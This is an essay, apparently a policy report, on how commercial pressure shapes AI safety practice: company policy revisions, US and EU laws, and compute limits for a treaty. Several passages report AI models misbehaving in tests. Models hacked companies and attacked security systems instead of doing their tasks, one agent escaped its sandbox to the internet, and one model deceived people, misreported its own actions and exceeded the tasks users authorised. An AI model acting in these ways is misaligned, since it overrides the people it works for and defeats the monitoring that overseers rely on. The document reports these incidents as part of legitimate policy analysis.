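*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions, a case that partly resembles OpenAI's. The article covers a warning by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, about how companies use models internally. Chan said that these models haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the companies have not always put internal safeguards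 in place. Published test results may therefore come from different conditions than those in which the developer has been running the model.

Chan thought that missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name one. The warning is informed opinion about a general practice. The two companies' admissions support it, but neither shows that anyone removed a safeguard to save time.

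### When the schedule gave way

OpenAI's first big slowdown of 2026 came less than three weeks after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's own policy required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this was possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. That week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

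As part of a wider slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was delayed longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI strengthened its protections. In one of its tests, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the older model. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that it used the time for safety work.

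OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the slowdown was announced. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date to compare it with.

OpenAI may also have had to slow down to keep its staff. Heidecke, who had defended the pace of testing in 2025, had recently left, as had other senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, moving fast can also hurt a company commercially, because losing researchers makes it harder to compete.

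The new protections soon failed when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI abandoned training that model, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed the repair and run more security tests. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as explaining that it had based its case for safety on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

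In a later statement proposing shared limits, OpenAI said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It also said that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals apply comparable standards. This matches the trust problem in the two-developer game.

On 28 September, just after that pause was announced, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing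 new model over safety concerns*. Jain added that it was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

Here a safety test clearly changed a launch plan, but the decision was easier for OpenAI than it might look. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that a spokesperson promised more would follow soon. Paying customers would also have noticed the model's faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason not to release it. The refusal covered only public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model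 internally, where most of the incidents had happened.

Independent researchers mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to find out how companies reach such decisions, which shouldn't depend solely on a voluntary process (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right but pointed out that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

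Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, a pause it disclosed in early September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November it postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its model weights better and make its models behave more reliably.

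Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited the internal use of one model while tests continued. Smaller research projects are going ahead. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

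Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the November decision. If that is right, the decision is the best example so far of a developer accepting a delay as a precaution rather than in response to a publicly known event. But January has not arrived, so the only evidence that the delay will hold is a promise.

The cost of the delay is also hard to measure. A late start to pre-training may not affect sales for months, and Anthropic had announced two new models on 9 November. Investors did not appear alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8%, at $99. Other news may have moved the price, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. The blogger thezvi, a regular critic of the company, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the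 right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

### Did commercial pressure cause the skipped steps?

The evidence that commercial pressure was the reason comes mainly from insiders. Testers blamed competition for the short tests of 2025, and the two employees in the 2026 case said that executives cited the release date. Amodei (2026), who heads the rival company Anthropic, takes a similar view of the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He has an interest in making this argument, because he wants laws that would also bind his competitors, but he is also making an admission about a race that Anthropic has joined.

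The link to the Hugging Face attack is weaker. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) said that no model planned for an upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it never meant to release. The prototype therefore had no launch date that could have rushed the tests. Pressure could still have contributed indirectly, for instance if work on upcoming products left too few engineers to extend the monitoring. It is also unclear whether the two employees were writing about these tests. Their emails are good evidence of how executives treated a warning, but they don't establish that the schedule caused the attack.

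Weak security practice is a plausible alternative explanation, because OpenAI was also slow to deal with problems that were not tied to a release date. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. DT Next reports that Stuckey first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. OpenAI did not give the report proper attention until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. It then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

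Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed very bad security and sloppy training of the models. He called the problem OpenAI's own "in some sense", but thought other companies were not much better. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security suggested that OpenAI had grown very fast and focused more on beating competitors than on securing its systems. In this account, weak security results partly from years of competition rather than from a decision about any single launch.

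Some incidents look like plain mistakes. OpenAI says that Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, meant to run its hacking tests without internet access but set up the environment wrongly. Anthropic's models got onto the internet through a similar error in tests that it ran with Irregular. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, deliberately gave models internet access to make its tests realistic. It then recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including a model's attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. Such incidents can therefore happen without commercial pressure, because testers underestimate what new models will do.

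Managers may also have honestly disagreed with their staff about the risk. OpenAI had tested the sealed environment, and its agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. An executive who trusted that environment could sincerely have thought extra monitoring unnecessary. This explanation is less convincing after late May, when a team saw agents on the internet, although the leaders responsible may not have heard about it. Commercial pressure could also have influenced a sincere judgment, since people who want to meet a deadline find it easier to believe that a risk is small.

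The public record doesn't show how often AI companies cut safety work to meet a release date, because leaks and company announcements are not random samples. Employees rarely tell reporters about tests that finished on time, and companies tend to announce the delays that make them look responsible. Suppose developers make 100 decisions in which safety work threatens a release date, and the public learns of 5 cuts and 18 delays. The true rate of cuts could be 10%, if staff leaked half of the 10 cuts and companies announced a fifth of the 90 delays. It could equally be 50%, if staff leaked a tenth of the 50 cuts and companies announced 36% of the 50 delays.

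The motives for delay are uncertain too. Hindustan Times mentions sceptics who think that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to put off their stock market listings, given the rising cost of computing power. Much of the restraint also came when companies had relatively little to lose by it. Several of the slowdowns followed embarrassing incidents. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the heads of four leading AI companies, including Altman and Amodei, had agreed that the industry needed to slow down, so a rival was less likely to use the delay to pull ahead.

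More leaks of the same kind would not do much to separate the explanations. Each of them predicts a different pattern in the companies' internal records:

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Staff skip more steps as a planned release approaches or just after a rival's launch, and fewer when the date moves back. |
| Inexperience | Staff make the same mistakes in tests that have no deadline, and make fewer once they have learned from an incident. |
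| Weak security practice | The company leaves similar gaps in office systems and other projects that nobody is rushing. |
| Honest disagreement | Managers record a low estimate of the risk before they know the schedule, and don't lower it as the release date approaches. |

The most useful study would compare tests of the same kind at a single company when the deadline was near and when it was distant. It would need a complete log of planned and finished tests, including those nobody complained about, with the reason for each skipped test recorded at the time. Reasons that managers give after an incident are much weaker evidence, because the managers already know what went wrong.

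## Do companies' own promises and current laws withstand the pressure?

A company can withdraw a safety promise by publishing a new version of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised theirs, and both now let rivals' conduct affect their own safety requirements. A law is harder to withdraw, but the American state laws on frontier AI mostly require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, so they hold the company only to what it chose to promise.

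### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI explains. The May 2025 version included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. For example, if a model reached the lowest weapons threshold, or if tests could not rule this out, Anthropic had to apply a specified set of protections.

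Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold a model back | When it lacks the safeguards that the model's abilities call for | In two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
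| What counts as safe enough | Safeguards that keep the risk below an acceptable level | A reasoned case that the benefits justify the risks, which may take rivals' models into account |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Required before a model crosses the next threshold | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

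Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post introducing the change. The thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models arrive before such a study ends. Some protections may be beyond any single company. RAND, a research organisation, judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Politicians had also come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels of protection so that they were easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

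Unclear tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The old promise was meant for cases where protection is impossible, since it required the company to stop if it could not make a model safe. Only the argument about rivals explains why stopping would be wrong, and it depends on rivals carrying on much as before. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this ignores many of the effects a lone pause might have. For instance, a pause by a leading company could alarm governments or give safety staff elsewhere a stronger case. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly supports the objection, because in it a company that credibly slows down leads its competitors to slow down too.

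The new policy keeps two promises to delay, but only for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will hold its own back until its protections match theirs.

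Neither promise applies when a rival is close and careless, which is when the temptation to skip safety work is greatest. The second also requires convincing evidence from every competitor, so a single doubtful one releases Anthropic from it. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case, all four will do so only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) found Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because of help from AI. The two promises take effect when the pace doubles, but version 3.0 measures that doubling against the pace of 2018–2024, so METR's finding doesn't settle whether they apply yet.

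Some later revisions went the other way. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since April to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Another revision that month made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but did not commit the company to doing so.

### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, but still preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach or a quiet policy change right before a release.

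A broader attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, presented the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) also lists Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety cites the dropped promise and alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

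The statement is notable because its signatories disagree about how fast AI should advance. At least one, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Their signatures are evidence of distrust, but only weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if safety became expensive.

Anthropic's conduct since then is mixed evidence. It postponed its next pre-training run in November, although no rule forced it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. So Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. But its staff, customers and rivals can no longer point to a rule for when it must, and that predictability is valuable in a race.

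### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. OpenAI introduced it as a "living document" in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and replaced it with a revised version in April 2025. The original levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the revision kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical comparison on LessWrong, acknowledges an argument for this change: OpenAI already allowed itself to release Medium-risk models, and every decent model would by then be at least Medium.

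The clause on rivals was more contentious. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism and names Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, among the critics.

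Outsiders can easily check only one of these conditions, the public acknowledgement. The others depend on OpenAI's judgment of its rivals and itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the safety staff's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The framework did lead OpenAI to slow work on Astra in August 2026.

Strategic pressure has weakened promises too. Several AI companies used to broadly prohibit military work, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now seek it, as Tegmark said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

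### How a conditional promise can unravel

Suppose companies A and B each promise to test their models for 30 days, but the promise lets them cut this to one day more than their least careful rival. Company C then releases a model after five days of tests, so A and B cut their own tests to six days. This shrinks C's head start, so C cuts to two days, and A and B follow with three. A and B have kept their promises and have always been more careful than C, yet they now test for 90% less time.

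OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if the company compares each cut with the original level of safety, because every cut looks small next to the situation that C has just created. The cuts can also start when a company wrongly concludes that a rival has skipped its tests.

Defenders of conditional promises reply that an unconditional one is worth little if everybody expects the company to abandon it under pressure. Their better argument is that a conditional promise can give a rival a reason to test that an unconditional one can't. In the two-developer game from earlier, if A tests no matter what, B gets 5 by testing and 6 by skipping, so B skips. If A credibly promises to test only as long as B does, B gets only 1.2 by skipping and does better by testing.

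For this to work, B must be able to see that A means it, and A must be able to see whether B has tested. This gets harder with more companies, since one careless company can release all the others from their promises. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei also signed.

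### The rules that now apply

Three laws bind frontier developers directly. The US federal government has added a review that companies can decline.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU after using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
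| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties need yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety policy and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | A state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above the same compute and revenue levels | Publish a safety policy and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
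| US federal review | Models that the National Security Agency (NSA) judges to have advanced hacking ability | None | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | None |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies.

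All three laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The state laws also face federal opposition. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 presidential order that seeks to counter state AI rules, and March 2026 recommendations to Congress for a single federal approach. thezvi notes that Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

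The federal review comes from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump had refused to sign that draft because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

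The NSA's director, in consultation with other security officials, decides which models qualify (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The test is classified and concerns hacking. A separate federal centre, CAISI, also tests models for biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order rules out any mandatory licence (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

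In practice, the government has more power than this suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process without published criteria, in which companies probably calculate that resisting would be worse for them than complying. While officials were designing the review, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Such a shutdown could cost a company far more than a state fine, but developers can't plan their safety work around a standard they don't know.

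On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

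### Missing duties, missing checks and small fines

The largest gap in American law is that no general rule requires a developer to hold back a model it has found to be dangerous. California and New York can enforce a promise to do so if it is in the developer's published safety policy, but the developer writes that policy. In California, the developer may later weaken the policy if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for these laws, so revising its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily change its legal duties. The EU goes further by letting the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposed law would also let regulators block internal training and use.

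Other duties are hard to check. Neither state law requires an independent audit, so officials depend largely on company reports, whistleblowers and visible accidents. Neither side in a federal review has to publish the results or even disclose that the review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Private testers do some of this work, but only with the developer's permission. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers report getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection that limits how many questions they can ask the model, so they can't run large tests before its release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason to soften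 their criticism, even if nobody asks them to.

For a single skipped test, the fine alone is also small compared with the value of an earlier release. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The EU's fine of 3% of annual turnover equals eleven days of revenue for a company of any size. The state fines matter more if a prosecutor can count many separate violations, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity.

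A larger fine would do nothing to make companies run a test that the law doesn't require, and little to make them run one that nobody would notice was missing. A bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, addresses both problems. De Mooy says it would require transparency, independent audits and security tests of frontier systems.

### Competitors abroad

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a covered model in Europe, so Chinese and American developers have the same duties there. But the EU's power over foreign developers comes from access to the European market, so it doesn't extend to a model that a foreign company or army trains and uses only at home. European officials also can't inspect a data centre in China or the United States without permission. If a foreign developer has already published a model's weights, ordering it to withdraw the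 model won't remove the copies that others have downloaded.

A strict national law can also reduce a country's lead. Suppose American rules delayed four successive generations of models by six weeks each, while Chinese developers kept their pace. The total delay would be 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, which is nearly all of a six-month lead and a little under half of a twelve-month one. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants the United States to keep, could slow the Chinese developers but wouldn't make them run any safety tests.

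The American framework is unpublished, and Conner asks whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, a national safety rule would make it harder for other countries to check that American models are safe. Even a published law gives foreign governments no right to check that developers obey it and no say if the legislature later weakens it.

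## What should a treaty limit measure?

Before a treaty can give each government a right to check on foreign developers and a say in later changes to the rules, the parties have to agree on what to limit. Nobody can measure danger directly, so the parties need a substitute that rises and falls with it. Ideally, developers would also know its value before training starts, outsiders could check it, and it would be hard to game. None of the five main candidates meets all four criteria.

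| Measure | Does it track danger? | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How easy is it to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well each year | Yes | Yes, from the chips and their running time | Fairly easy, for instance by splitting a run |
| Installed computing speed | Loosely, since the same chips have many uses | Yes | Yes, at large sites | Fairly easy, by spreading chips over small sites |
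| Tested capabilities | Better than the other measurable quantities | No | Only with access to the model | Harder for a company with customers than for an army |
| Perplexity | Well for pre-training, poorly for later stages | No, but known before the later stages | Only with access to the model | Easy |
| Estimated risk | Perfectly, if the estimate is right | Only as a forecast | They can check the reasoning but not the number | Easy, through the choice of assumptions |

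### Limits on computing

Training compute is the usual choice because developers can calculate it in advance and inspectors can check it without seeing the model. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A company could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that forecasts the weather or one that finds flaws in software.

Installed computing speed is the number of operations per second that the chips at a site can perform. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on speed also restricts the use of finished models. Speed also determines how soon a site can exceed a limit on training compute. At 40% utilisation, a site rated at 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100 chips) needs 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^27.

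Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use both measures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. Their draft has three tiers:

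- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers are free to train.

The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because the cap is in H100-equivalents, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

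At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but five years to reach 10^24, so a small group with unmonitored chips could evade the approval rule within three weeks but would struggle to break the ban. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, which is why the draft requires monitoring of large clusters.

The ban starts below the amount of compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They accept that the world would lose some useful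 AI as a result.

Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

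| Rule | Scher | Al Ramiah | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Approval, licence or monitoring for training above | 10^22 FLOP | None | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on training after pre-training above | 10^23 FLOP | None | None, but changes that add capability need a licence | None |
| Ban on computing speed above | None | None | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |
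| Licence or monitoring for computing speed above | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) | None | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a new training run the size of gpt-oss-120B's, while Miotti and Aguirre would not require a licence for it.

The limits probably differ mainly because they serve different purposes. A ban at 10^24 FLOP stops progress at the frontier, while a ban at 10^27 leaves room for growth and relies on licences to keep it safe. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5 in 2025 had it followed its earlier trend, but it used far less.

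Proposers also have to guess how much capability a given amount of compute will produce in the future. Those who expect algorithms to improve quickly, or want a treaty to last for decades without changes, will choose a lower limit. But a lower limit is more expensive to enforce because it covers more companies and smaller sites.

### How a fixed compute limit loosens

If a better algorithm needs only a third of the arithmetic for the same result, developers can get three times as much out of the same limit. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g every year. After t years, a run of C operations is worth

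C × g^t

in terms of the first year's algorithms. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to divide the limit by g^t. The table starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that g is 3, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Years since the treaty began | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth in first-year terms | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
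| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After four years, the ban would have to begin almost where Scher and colleagues now let people train freely.

The rate may rise as AI does more of the research. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That figure describes capabilities rather than algorithms. But if efficiency also improved twice as fast, it would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the four years in the table would shrink to two.

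The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the Californian and New York laws has already loosened in this way. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

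Even developers find it hard to predict how much compute they will need. Willison (2025) quotes a writer's report that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. A lawmaker who read this could reasonably have expected a 10^26 FLOP threshold to cover most of Anthropic's leading models by now.

Computing power is still scarce, and developers use huge amounts of it for experiments and to generate training data. A limit on single training runs doesn't cover that work. A treaty could therefore slow progress more by limiting a developer's total computing power, but that would also restrict the developer's ordinary business.

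### Capability that training compute doesn't count

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable after pre-training. Transformer cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Under a limit that measured only pre-training compute, the newer model would have counted as the smaller risk.

Counting both stages fixes part of this problem, but a developer could still start from a model published before the treaty and use its whole compute allowance on reinforcement learning. The draft by Scher and colleagues closes much of this gap with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on later training.

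A model can also do better when it has longer to work on a problem. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and one with a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed. A limit on installed speed at least restricts how many long attempts a site can run at once.

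Developers can get around a limit more directly by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report that Anthropic did something similar in 2024. The company reportedly finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but instead of releasing it, used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers.

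Suppose training the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the small one took 5 × 10^23. The small model is within a limit of 10^24 FLOP, although much of its ability comes from a training run that used 50 times that limit. A treaty could count the large model's compute towards the small one's total, but inspectors would then need to know where the small model's training data came from.

Followers may gain a lot by learning from a leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The estimate covers distillation and other copying, such as adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. It also implies that limits on the leaders would slow their followers, who would have fewer new models to learn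 from. This weakens the fear that a country would lose its lead by slowing down.

Finally, developers may keep their training runs just below a threshold. If expensive duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, a company can avoid them by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 and give up only 1% of its compute. It could also continue the training later as a separate project, unless the treaty counts all the training that went into a model. McCandlish's disclosure doesn't look like evidence of developers stopping just short, since many of the models were far below the threshold.

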